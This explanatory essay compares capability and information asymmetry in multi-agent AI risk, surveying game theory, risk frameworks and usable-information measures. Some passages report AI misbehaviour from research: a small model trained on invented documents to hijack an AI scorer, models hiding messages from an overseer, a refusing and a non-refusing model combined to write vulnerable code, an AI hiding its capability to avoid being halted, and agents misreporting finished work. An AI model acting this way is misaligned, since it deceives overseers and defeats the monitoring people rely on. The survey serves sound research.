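# Capability asymmetry and information asymmetry in multi-agent AI risk

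## What each asymmetry is, with simple examples

In an *information asymmetry*, one agent has facts or observations relevant to the interaction that the other lacks. For example, the seller of a used car may know how well the engine runs when the buyer does not. In a *capability asymmetry*, one agent can do more with the same facts because it reasons better, has more compute (computing power) or is strategically more sophisticated. For example, a strong chess player has an advantage over a weak one even though both see the same board.

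Economists have studied information asymmetry for more than half a century, and AI researchers have adopted the idea. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists it among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. Such agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders, so the people they act for stand to lose when one agent outmaneuvers another. Capability asymmetry has had less attention, partly because the theory economists used to study the effects of private knowledge did not allow for differences in skill.

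### Games between perfect reasoners

That theory is game theory, in which a *game* is any situation where each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies the player's choice at every point where they might have to make one.

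The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which takes two to catch, or settle for a hare. Suppose a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare 1, and waiting alone for the stag 0. Whether both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. Each of these outcomes is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

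A fact that only one player in a game knows, such as the lowest price a seller would accept, is *private information*. Game theorists have elaborate tools for handling it, but they usually assume that all players reason equally well. The standard player instantly and effortlessly draws every conclusion that the facts support, and assumes that everyone else does too. *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) calls this "symmetric perfect rationality" and describes much of game theory as built on it. All real agents, including AI systems, are *bounded agents*, which miss some of those conclusions because their time, memory or reasoning depth is limited.

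### Used cars: same skill, different facts

Suppose a used car in working order is worth $1,000, and one car in five is a "lemon" that looks fine but is worth nothing. A buyer who cannot tell them apart has an 80% chance of getting a car worth $1,000, and so will pay at most $800. Sellers know which cars are good, and the owners of good cars will not sell for $800, so only lemons stay on sale. Buyers realize this and stop buying, and the market closes. Akerlof made this argument in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), and the figures come from *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, a paper on financial contracts.

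In Akerlof's own version, no cars are sold at all, even though both sides could gain from every sale. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at any price.

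The market closes because buyers reason well about what a seller's willingness to sell implies. The owner of the good car loses too, even though she knows more than the buyers. She would gladly share what she knows, but, as Hammond and colleagues point out, the buyer cannot take her word at face value. The usual remedies, such as repair records, a six-month warranty or a dealer's reputation, therefore give the buyer facts or a reason to believe what the seller says. Trade can also resume if the owner needs cash badly enough to value her car at $200 less than the buyer does.

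### Chess: same facts, different skill

Both chess players see the whole board, know the rules and have watched every move. The stronger one still wins most of the time.

This seems to conflict with the best-known theorem about chess, which goes back to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913. The theorem is that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both sides can force a draw. The usual modern proof assumes rules that eventually end every game, and works backwards from the finished positions, each labelled as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if they can reach a position labelled as their win, a draw if the best they can reach is a draw, and otherwise a loss. Repeating this step eventually labels the opening position. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) shows that Zermelo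 did not argue this way and cared more about how many moves a forced win takes. It traces the clear statement of the three-way result to a 1928–29 paper by László Kalmár.

So two perfect reasoners would reach the same result every time they played, whoever they were. Nobody knows which of the three results it is, because working back through all the positions is far beyond any computer. The result of a real game depends on how well each player chooses moves when there are too many possibilities to search, and the standard model has no variable for that skill.

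In March 2016, DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in the second game was a mistake, even though they could see every stone on the board. The move helped AlphaGo win that game. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) uses the episode to introduce "asymmetric understanding", in which one party can model the other's responses while the other systematically misreads it.

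### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Chess clearly shows that skill matters, but it has no simple scale for skill. There is one in a much smaller game, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average pick wins.

A player who gives no thought to the others might pick anything, which averages out at 50. A player who expects that from the others should pick two-thirds of 50. A player who expects the others to have got that far should take two-thirds again, and so on down:

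| Level | What the player expects of the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | 50 on average |
| 1 | Level 0 | 33.33 |
| 2 | Level 1 | 22.22 |
| 3 | Level 2 | 14.81 |
| No limit | Perfect reasoning by everyone | 0 |

In *level-k* reasoning, a player at level *k* guesses 50 × (2/3)^*k*. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because otherwise the player with the highest number would have a better chance with a lower one.

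Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four sessions. The average first guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Given those guesses, the best pick was about 25, which is close to level 2. A perfect reasoner who assumed the others were also perfect would have picked 0 and lost. An agent wins by reasoning one step further than the others, and it can lose by reasoning too far. Doing well therefore requires both the ability to reason many steps ahead and good judgement of where the other players will stop.

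Language models seem to reason somewhat more deeply than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which leading models guessed about 18 and people about 37. Against people who average 37, the target is just under 25, so a guess of 18 beats the typical human guess but loses to a player who simply knows how people tend to play. From his own experiments on one family of models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Teo concludes that a model's size determines its level of reasoning and that models do not change that level as a repeated game goes on.

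*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that separates how deeply a model reasons from how well it judges other players. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, face opponents at reasoning levels 0 to 9. The model gets either a description of how deeply its opponent reasons or only a sample of the opponent's past moves, from which it has to infer the level. The correct reply is always one level above the opponent.

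### What belongs to capability, and what does not

Capability includes *reasoning quality*, which is how reliably an agent draws correct conclusions from given facts; *compute and speed*, which determine how much the agent can work through before it has to act; and *strategic sophistication*, which is skill at reasoning about agents who are themselves reasoning about you. An agent can have one without another. For example, the logician who picks 0 has excellent reasoning quality but poor strategic sense. A capability gap doesn't have to come from native ability. Liu and Miao trace such gaps to expertise, computational resources and bandwidth, and compare a pharmaceutical company promoting one drug with the regulator that has to evaluate it. Expertise doesn't fit neatly under capability, though, because much of it consists of remembered facts, which are information.

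Memory belongs in the same category as compute, and a small example from Liu and Miao shows how a shortage of it can be exploited. A decision-maker must answer yes or no to a question, using evidence from an interested party who knows the truth and wants a yes regardless. This party can stop the flow of evidence but cannot fake it. The decision-maker has only enough memory for three states: leaning no, undecided, and settled on yes. Each favourable signal moves it up a step and each unfavourable one moves it down, until it settles on yes and stops listening. The interested party can therefore keep the evidence coming until a chance run of favourable signals produces a yes, which happens eventually whatever the truth is.

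Two other things are often called capability but are better treated separately. One is bargaining position, meaning better alternatives or more resources. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, has a summary headed "Capability Asymmetry" that compares 140 divisions with 16 and 1,944 warheads with 347. These are differences in resources, and a general of any ability could command either force.

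Position is also easy to confuse with knowledge of it. In a bargaining experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier in some conditions receives confirmation that the purchaser is in a hurry and has no other supplier. The lack of alternatives puts the purchaser in a weak position, and knowing about it gives the supplier an information advantage. How much the supplier raises the price by using that knowledge depends at least partly on capability.

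The other is uncertainty about who is stronger. When only the agent knows its own ability, the problem resembles the used-car market. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that may be highly capable and may hide it, at some loss to itself. Humans in the model would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because it might be misaligned, so a capable AI can benefit from hiding. Suppose half of all AIs are highly capable, all of those hide it, and evaluation catches half of them. Then of every 100 AIs, 75 look weak, but 25 of those are highly capable. Better evaluation would show the humans which AIs are highly capable, but it wouldn't make those AIs any less capable.

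### The disclosure test

A thought experiment, the *disclosure test*, separates the two asymmetries in most cases. We imagine giving the weaker agent all the data the stronger one has and consider whether it would still be at a disadvantage. "Data" here means facts and observations, not conclusions. If a grandmaster told a beginner the best move at every turn, the beginner would play like a grandmaster, and the test would miss the difference in capability. Whether such a conclusion is itself a kind of information is an important and open question.

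In the used-car market, the disadvantage disappears once buyers know what the sellers know. They will then pay up to $1,000 for a good car and nothing for a lemon. In Akerlof's version, every car can then go to someone who values it more, for an average gain of half a unit per car, provided the buyers have the money. Akerlof adds that the two sides only need to share the same estimate of each car's quality, even a rough one. If the sellers in the $1,000 example knew as little as the buyers, all the cars could sell at $800. The beginner at chess keeps losing because there is no hidden information to share.

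The guessing game falls in between. After each round, Nagel put every guess, the average and the winning target on the blackboard. The median guess in her four sessions began between 28 and 35 and was 10 or lower in all of them by the fourth round, so the data clearly changed how people played. The most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps, now counted down from the previous round's average. But in most sessions two steps was also about the best reply through the third round, so players had little reason to go further, and the result doesn't prove that data cannot deepen reasoning. Data can also substitute for skill here. A newcomer who had read Nagel's results could pick 25 in the first round and have a good chance of winning without much reasoning.

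If an agent is still at a disadvantage after learning everything the other agent knows, the cause may be its position rather than its capability. For example, a buyer with only one possible supplier will still get a poor price after learning everything the supplier knows. Replacing the buyer with a more capable agent tests for this. If the replacement does no better, the position is the cause. *Exploitation* means leaving the other agent with a worse outcome than it would get against an opponent of its own ability in the same situation, so a bad deal caused by a bad position is not exploitation.

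A problem can pass the test and still depend partly on capability. Liu and Miao's forgetful decision-maker would be safe if someone told it the truth, so its problem looks like a lack of information. But with more memory, it could also have waited for stronger evidence before reaching a conclusion, and got closer to the truth without help.

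## How multi-agent risk frameworks treat capability differences

Risk frameworks list the ways groups of AI agents can fail and the conditions that make failure more likely. They often have an entry on information asymmetry but rarely a separate one on capability asymmetry. Instead, they cover capability asymmetry under other names and in other sections, sometimes within the entry on information.

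### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one example, two AI drivers, one trained on American rules and the other on Indian rules, pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they should compete, as when the pricing software of rival petrol stations keeps prices high.

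Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- *Information asymmetries*: agents have "different levels of information bearing on a joint action".
- *Network effects*: small changes in the agents or their connections change the behaviour of the whole group.
- *Selection pressures*: training and competition favour undesirable traits.
- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops.
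- *Commitment and trust*: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats.
- *Emergent agency*: a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has.
- *Multi-agent security*: large numbers of agents open up new kinds of attack.

Hammond and colleagues stress that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, private information might start a conflict, feedback loops might escalate it, and a lack of trust might keep the agents from settling it. So the fact that they don't list capability asymmetry doesn't mean they think it is harmless.

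The three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) don't cover a stronger agent exploiting a weaker one, partly because of how conflict is defined. Suppose two agents can gain 100 between them by trading. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, which counts as conflict. If the stronger agent talks the weaker one into a split of 95 to 5, the outcome doesn't count as conflict, because every split that is better for the weaker agent is worse for the stronger one. It isn't miscoordination either, because the agents want different things, and it isn't collusion, because no third party is harmed. Yet the weaker agent has been exploited if it would have got 50 from an opponent of its own ability.

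### Capability in the rest of the framework

The most explicit remark on capability comes in the discussion of bargaining. An agent that doesn't know what its counterpart would accept has to weigh asking for more against the risk of refusal, and sometimes the two sides' demands are incompatible. Hammond and colleagues write that such failures come from strategic incentives "rather than a lack of capabilities", so general progress in AI may not fix them. Even two highly capable negotiators have reason to hide their lowest acceptable price. The remark concerns the level of capability, and leaves open what happens when one negotiator is much more capable than the other.

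The same passage also covers uncertainty about capability. Two agents that are unsure of each other's capabilities and objectives may end up in a damaging conflict that both could have avoided. This can happen even when they are equally strong.

A paragraph later, Hammond and colleagues say that gaps between models in size and in the scale of training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another, citing 2024 work by Haghtalab and colleagues. They put this point in the section on information asymmetry, although model size is a matter of capability and training data contributes to both skill and knowledge. They also refer readers to a later section on ethics.

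Another case of deception, listed under collusion, is *steganography*, the hiding of a secret message in innocent-looking text. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues in 2024, one language model had to get a message to another past an overseer of equal ability. GPT-2 never succeeded, while Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 16% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-4 26%. Success thus rose with capability even though the overseer was as capable as the sender. It also rose significantly with an information asymmetry, when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The experiments did not include a weaker overseer, so they do not show the effect of a capability gap.

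In their section on selection pressures, Hammond and colleagues treat capability gaps as temporary. Agents exploit each other's weaknesses, which forces them to fix those weaknesses and acquire new skills. DeepMind used this effect deliberately when it trained AlphaGo through self-play. Hammond and colleagues worry that the process could produce abilities nobody planned once agents are in general use. In one experiment they cite, an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. They say less about the agent that is behind at any given moment, even though the others are exploiting it.

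The section on security describes a case in which an attacker uses two models of unequal ability to harm a third party, without either model exploiting the other. Jones and colleagues (2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that complies but cannot do the difficult parts. An attacker can divide a malicious task so that the strong model gets the difficult, harmless-looking pieces and the weak one gets the rest. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 70B without safeguards, used together, succeeded 43% of the time.

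Hammond and colleagues also ran a security experiment of their own, in which information about a vulnerability let a smaller model manipulate a larger one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can hijack a language model. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When it believed that another model would do the scoring, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases, and it got a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to return a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it believed that the scorer was human.

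Hammond and colleagues discuss capability gaps most fully in their section on ethics, under the heading "Agentic Inequality". Stronger or more numerous agents might more easily persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones, in ways that regulation would struggle to capture. They fear a world in which "might makes right". They did not think that access to AI was much more unequal in early 2025 than access to other internet services. But newer models perform better when they use more computation on each answer, so an owner who pays more may get a better negotiator. Part of their remedy is to build agents that can withstand the strategic efforts of more powerful ones. They probably put the subject under ethics because the harm is an unfair share, as in the 95-to-5 split, and their failure modes cover only breakdowns and unwanted cooperation.

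### A formal model with room for information

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* has a longer and more specific list of fifteen risks, which it tests in simulation. Five involve agents exploiting incentives, two involve groups judging poorly, and five involve groups that cannot adapt when their instructions are unclear or out of date. The other three are overuse of shared resources, steganography, and the gradual distortion of a message as it passes from agent to agent.

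Two of the fifteen failures on the list depend on private information. In "strategic information withholding or misreporting", an agent that knows more than its partners omits or distorts facts to improve its own payoff. In "information asymmetry exploitation", an agent uses what it knows about a counterpart's constraints to make offers that capture as much of the gain as possible. The 95-to-5 split is an example of the second, and it counts as a failure here because the list's criteria include fairness as well as efficiency. The list has no entry for an agent that gets the same split by being smarter than its counterpart.

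The paper's formal model suggests why. Each agent *i* has an *information partition*, which groups together the states of the world it cannot tell apart. An agent that can separate more states knows more. Each agent also has a *policy*, π*ᵢ* : *Hᵢ* → Δ(*Aᵢ*), which uses the agent's history *Hᵢ* (everything it has observed, received and done) to assign a probability to each action in *Aᵢ*, the set of actions open to it.

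The model therefore represents a difference in information directly, as a difference between two partitions. A difference in capability could appear only in the policies. Two agents with the same history and goals might have different policies, and one might earn more reward. But the model has no variable for the reasoning or computation behind a policy, so it cannot represent how far apart two agents are in ability or what it would take to close the gap.

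Capability does come up in the discussion of the list as a whole, in a warning that increasing capability can amplify both strategic exploitation and a group's overconfident agreement on a wrong answer. Like the remark about bargaining in Hammond and colleagues, the warning concerns how capable agents are, not how much they differ in capability.

### From weak agents to unequal ones

The Gradient Institute has published two frameworks with support from the Australian government, and its approach changed between them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) covers agents that all belong to one organisation. It concentrates on the limits of capability rather than deception, because Reid and colleagues thought most risks to organisations at the time came from agents that were not capable enough.

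Their six failure modes reflect this choice. Errors cascade between agents, agents misunderstand one another, agents built on similar models share blind spots, and agents go along with a mistaken consensus. Agents may also pursue separate tasks in ways that harm the whole. The sixth is "deficient theory of mind", in which agents make wrong assumptions about what other agents know, want or will do.

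The 2025 framework gives the example of a retailer with three agents. One predicts that demand for retro games consoles will rise by 300% and passes the forecast to the other two. The inventory agent places huge orders on the assumption that prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%, which eliminates the demand, and the company is left with warehouses full of unsold consoles. Neither the inventory agent nor the pricing agent considered what the other would do with the forecast. This is a failure of capability with no capability *asymmetry*, because the two agents are equally bad at predicting each other. If only one of them could predict the other, it would have an advantage. There was little reason to consider that advantage in the 2025 framework, because every agent worked for the same company.

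The framework also describes why agents are hard to rank by ability. Language models have "spiky" capability profiles, meaning they are very strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at closely related ones. In another invented example, a forecasting agent handles complex market indicators well but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". Agents are also poor judges of each other's competence, so a weak agent may not notice that it is dealing with a strong one.

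A year later, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) extended the analysis to agents with different owners. It distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations operate under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. It lists nine new risk factors for the second setting. The first, "Information and capability asymmetries", applies when agents have unequal access to strategically useful information or unequal ability to use it.

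Capability asymmetry contributes to the spread of malicious instructions from agent to agent and to deceptive bargaining. In deceptive bargaining, an agent may misstate its position, for instance by claiming to have finished a job when it has not. It may behave well until the stakes are highest and then break its word. Or it may find a flaw in the other agent and build a strategy around it, which Reid and colleagues call "policy exploitation". They consider this most viable when the agents differ in capability, since the stronger agent is better placed to find and use the flaw.

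A false claim about a finished job works only if the other side cannot see the job, so it depends on private information. Finding a flaw in an opponent's strategy mostly takes skill, and an agent could do it by watching the opponent's moves, which both sides can see. An agent could also learn of the flaw from a tip, as the film-review experiment shows. An assessor can learn from the joint entry that deceptive bargaining is likely, but not whether the weaker agent lacks facts or ability.

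For systems with a single owner, the 2026 list has ten risk factors, none of which covers asymmetries between agents. That makes sense if such asymmetries mainly do harm when interests diverge, since a strong agent has less reason to exploit a weak one that works for the same company. But one factor, "Agent throughput exceeding human review", describes a capability gap between agents and the people who supervise them. It applies when agents act faster than their supervisors can check, and the supervisors would still be at a disadvantage even if they could see every record.

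### Five kinds of quality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about fairness, comes closest to a full account of capability differences. It develops the theme that Hammond and colleagues had placed under ethics, and Hammond also co-authored this paper. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues examine how access to AI agents could affect the distribution of power among people and organisations. Access differs in three dimensions: *availability* (whether someone can use an agent), *quality* (how good the agent is) and *quantity* (how many agents someone can run).

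Quality has five axes, and they don't all belong to capability as distinct from information:

| Axis | What it covers | Information or capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Core intelligence | World knowledge, handling of different kinds of data, reasoning, planning | Mostly capability, but world knowledge is information |
| Speed and throughput | How quickly an agent responds and how much data it can process | Capability |
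| Reliability | How consistently it performs across tasks | Capability |
| Tool use | Access to outside systems, such as private databases and live data feeds, and skill in using them | Both |
| Disposition | Tendencies such as aggressiveness or politeness | Neither |

Differences in disposition are neither capability asymmetries nor information asymmetries, because agents of similar ability can behave very differently. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which populations of models with similar initial capabilities played a repeated game that rewarded cooperation. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time across generations, while Gemini populations often fell below 60%.

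Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use, the two axes that combine information with capability, to matter most for inequality. If one company's purchasing agent does better than another's because it has a private price database, the other company could catch up by buying the same data, but that won't help if the first agent does better because it plans further ahead. A measure of overall quality would not distinguish between these cases.

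Several limited agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, though the benefit shrinks when they use similar models or tools. An owner's strength in a negotiation therefore depends on everything they can deploy, so comparing only the two negotiating agents may be misleading.

Unlike the other frameworks, *Agentic Inequality* treats harm to the weaker party as a central concern. Sharp and colleagues argue that capability differences could lead directly to worse outcomes for that party in negotiations between consumers and firms, and between firms of unequal means. Existing law may offer little help, because the disadvantage can build up over many small dealings without any single identifiable wrong.

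### Where a capability gap belongs

These texts support three ways of classifying a capability gap: as a kind of information asymmetry, as an influence on every other risk factor, or as a separate factor. None of the texts argues for any of the three at length.

Hammond and colleagues lean towards treating capability differences as differences in information when they discuss bargaining and deception, and so does the formal model in *Emergent Risks*. The main advantage of this approach is that a framework can use game theory's many existing results on private information. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover cases like that of a chess beginner, who can see the whole board but can't work out the best moves.

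If capability instead affects every risk, it may not need its own entry. *Emergent Risks* supports this view with its warning about increasing capability, as do scattered mentions in Hammond and colleagues that more capable models are better at deceiving, hiding messages and carrying out attacks. But greater capability doesn't always increase risk. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, while conflict and collusion may get worse. The general level of capability also doesn't measure the gap between agents. Two strong agents and two weak agents both have a gap of zero, and an assessor who looked only at the level would have no reason to single out a strong agent paired with a weak one.

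There are also good reasons to leave capability gaps off a list of risks altogether. One agent may be stronger than another at arithmetic but weaker at persuasion, so there may be no fact about which is more capable overall. What looks like a lack of ability can also have a simpler cause. The 2026 Gradient report quotes engineers at GitHub who blame failures between cooperating agents on "missing structure, not model capability". Finally, a framework that treated every difference as a danger could push organisations towards using similar agents, which could be worse because agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs at the same time.

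These objections apply more to a single capability score than to a separate entry for capability. An assessor can still compare two agents on the task they are about to perform, such as negotiating a price. *Agentic Inequality* comes closest to giving capability a separate entry, and the 2026 Gradient report goes partway by naming it alongside information. The best argument for a separate entry is policy exploitation, which can work without any private facts, so an entry for information alone would not cover it. There is still little evidence on how often it happens. Sharp and colleagues list as an open question how far better agents can persuade or manipulate weaker ones, and they suggest measuring this by having agents of different quality compete in controlled strategic interactions.

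## Whether a capability gap can be restated as an information gap

A chess beginner loses to a grandmaster because she doesn't know which move is best, and the grandmaster does. Described this way, the gap is a difference in knowledge, which game theorists have studied since the 1960s. If capability gaps in general can be restated like this, a risk framework that lists information asymmetry already covers capability, and what economists learned about information asymmetry from used-car markets should apply to agents that differ only in skill. The disclosure test rests on the opposite assumption, since it counts facts and observations as data but leaves out conclusions such as the best move.

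### Not knowing what follows from what you know

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1967–68 how to analyse games whose players are unsure about one another. Each player has a *type*, covering everything private about them, such as their costs or beliefs. Chance draws the types at the start, each player sees only their own, and everyone knows the probabilities. Uncertainty about almost anything then becomes uncertainty about which types chance drew. One could model skill in chess by letting some types of player receive the best move as a private signal.

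The obstacle is the assumption that every type is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, shows how strong this assumption is with an example. Someone offers you either $100 or a box, and writes on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise holds $200. Suppose the digit isn't 1. The blackboard and the definition of a square root together imply that the box holds $200, so standard theory predicts that a rational person will take it. But a real person who hasn't worked out the digit may sensibly take the $100.

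Standard theory describes uncertainty with a set of *states of the world*, each a complete and consistent description of how things might be. You know a fact if it is true in every state you consider possible. √2 has its correct digits in every consistent state, so the box holds $200 in all of them and is equivalent, under the theory, to a certain $200.

In games, assuming logical omniscience causes trouble even for very strong agents. Oesterheld and colleagues point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the assumption produces contradictions when an agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent itself, as it does when an opponent is reasoning about the agent.

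Philosophers drop the assumption by adding states that are logically impossible but that the agent hasn't ruled out, known as "impossible possible worlds". Lipman traces this method to Jaakko Hintikka. In one of these states, the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1. A person who prefers the $100 gives that state some probability. Her failure to do the arithmetic then looks exactly like a lack of information, and the usual mathematics of probability and utility applies to it.

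Adding every impossible state at once creates new problems. Covering bets on the first 10,000 digits of √2 takes at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible. The theory requires the agent to have orderly preferences over all those bets, which is demanding for an agent that is supposed to be bad at reasoning. The agent also needs sensible preferences for the case where it learns a contradiction, such as that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B $10 more than C, and C $10 more than A. Leonard Savage, who created the standard theory, suspected that giving up logical omniscience would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

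Lipman avoids these problems by deriving the agent's set of states from its choices. He starts with the logically consistent states and takes as given how the agent chooses after each piece of information it might receive. If two logically equivalent statements lead to different choices, the agent evidently hasn't noticed the equivalence, so Lipman adds an impossible state in which one statement is true and the other false. He proves that, under certain conditions on those choices, the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of states. The agent's poor reasoning is then mathematically equivalent to missing information in this model.

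### A number and its factors

Suppose two agents both see the number 39888977, an example from *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*. It is the product of two primes, 7019 and 5683, and the number completely determines these factors. Multiplying the primes takes one step, but an agent that looks for them by trying each prime in turn will reach 5683 only on its 748th division. A computer can do this in an instant, while a person with a pencil would need a very long day.

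Factoring becomes harder relative to multiplying as the number of digits grows. Anyone can make a 1,000-digit number by multiplying two large primes, but no computer using the methods known when the paper appeared could recover the primes in any plausible time. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

The paper describes a hypothetical financial contract that exploits this. The contract contains a 10,000-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller chose the factors, so she can value the contract about as well as anyone can forecast unemployment, but even a large investment bank would not know what to pay for it.

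The seller may be no better at arithmetic than the bank. She knows the factors because she picked them, and disclosing them would remove her advantage, so this is an information asymmetry under the disclosure test. But the bank already has the number, and a perfect reasoner could work out the factors from it, so the seller's information is private only because everyone's capability is limited.

Now suppose a third party wrote the contract, and one of two possible buyers has a computer fast enough to factor the number. The slower buyer is ignorant of the same fact the bank was, but here the cause is a capability asymmetry. The two cases look identical to the ignorant party, which is probably the best intuitive argument for treating capability gaps as information gaps.

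### Information that depends on the observer

Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, introduced in 1948, does not distinguish between having a number and being able to factor it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this difference by defining *usable information* as what an observer with given computational limits can extract from data.

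Let V be the set of prediction methods that an agent is able to use. Each method *f* looks at the evidence *x* and gives a probability to every possible value of the unknown *y*. The agent's surprise when it learns the truth is −log *f*(*y* | *x*), which is small if it had given the truth a high probability. Its remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of its methods can achieve:

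Hᵥ(Y | X) = the minimum, over all *f* in V, of the average of −log *f*(*y* | *x*)

Usable information is the amount by which the evidence reduces that uncertainty, where ∅ stands for having no evidence:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, the result equals Shannon's measure.

For example, let X be the product of two large primes and Y the last digit of the smaller prime. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so every agent has about 2 bits of uncertainty about Y before seeing X. Seeing X removes all of that uncertainty for an agent that can factor it, so X contains 2 bits of usable information for that agent. Another agent can only read the last digit of X. If X is 39888977, the final 7 could come from 1 × 7, 7 × 1, 3 × 9 or 9 × 3, so all four values of Y remain equally likely and the usable information is zero. Shannon's measure gives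 2 bits for both agents.

Computation can create usable information. This violates the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of Shannon's theory that processing data cannot increase what they reveal about something else. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages reveal as much about the opponent's plans as the original text does, because anyone with unlimited computation could decipher them. But a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from them, so deciphering them raises their usable information for that reader to whatever the plain text reveals.

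Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the patterns an observer can learn from what looks random to it. Suppose the observer has a time limit *t*. Among all programs P that run within the limit, we look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data with the program's help. For the best program, |P| is the data's *epiplexity*, or learnable structure. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable. With more time, an observer typically finds more structure in the same data and less randomness.

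Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. Each row changes 48 times under a simple rule that determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under one rule, the models learned the pattern quickly because there was little to learn. Under another, they made no progress, as if the rows were noise. Under a third, they kept improving with more computation and extracted a lot of structure. An observer with unlimited time could have predicted every row exactly by applying the rule.

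Both measures express a capability gap in bits, as the restatement requires, but each formula takes the data and the agent's abilities (the methods in V or the time limit *t*) as separate inputs. Two agents can differ in usable information because they saw different data or because they can use different methods. The disclosure test amounts to giving both agents the same X, so any remaining difference in Iᵥ must come from V. Usable information therefore measures the effects of both asymmetries on one scale but keeps their causes separate.

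### New weaknesses in existing cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

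Two days earlier, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told journalists that a recent discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.

Cryptographers normally publish algorithms before the public relies on them, so that other experts can try to break them. If the affected algorithms went through this process, anyone could have studied the same mathematics for years, and the companies' advantage came from drawing a conclusion that others had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier, public case of the same kind. Researchers used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly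 weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

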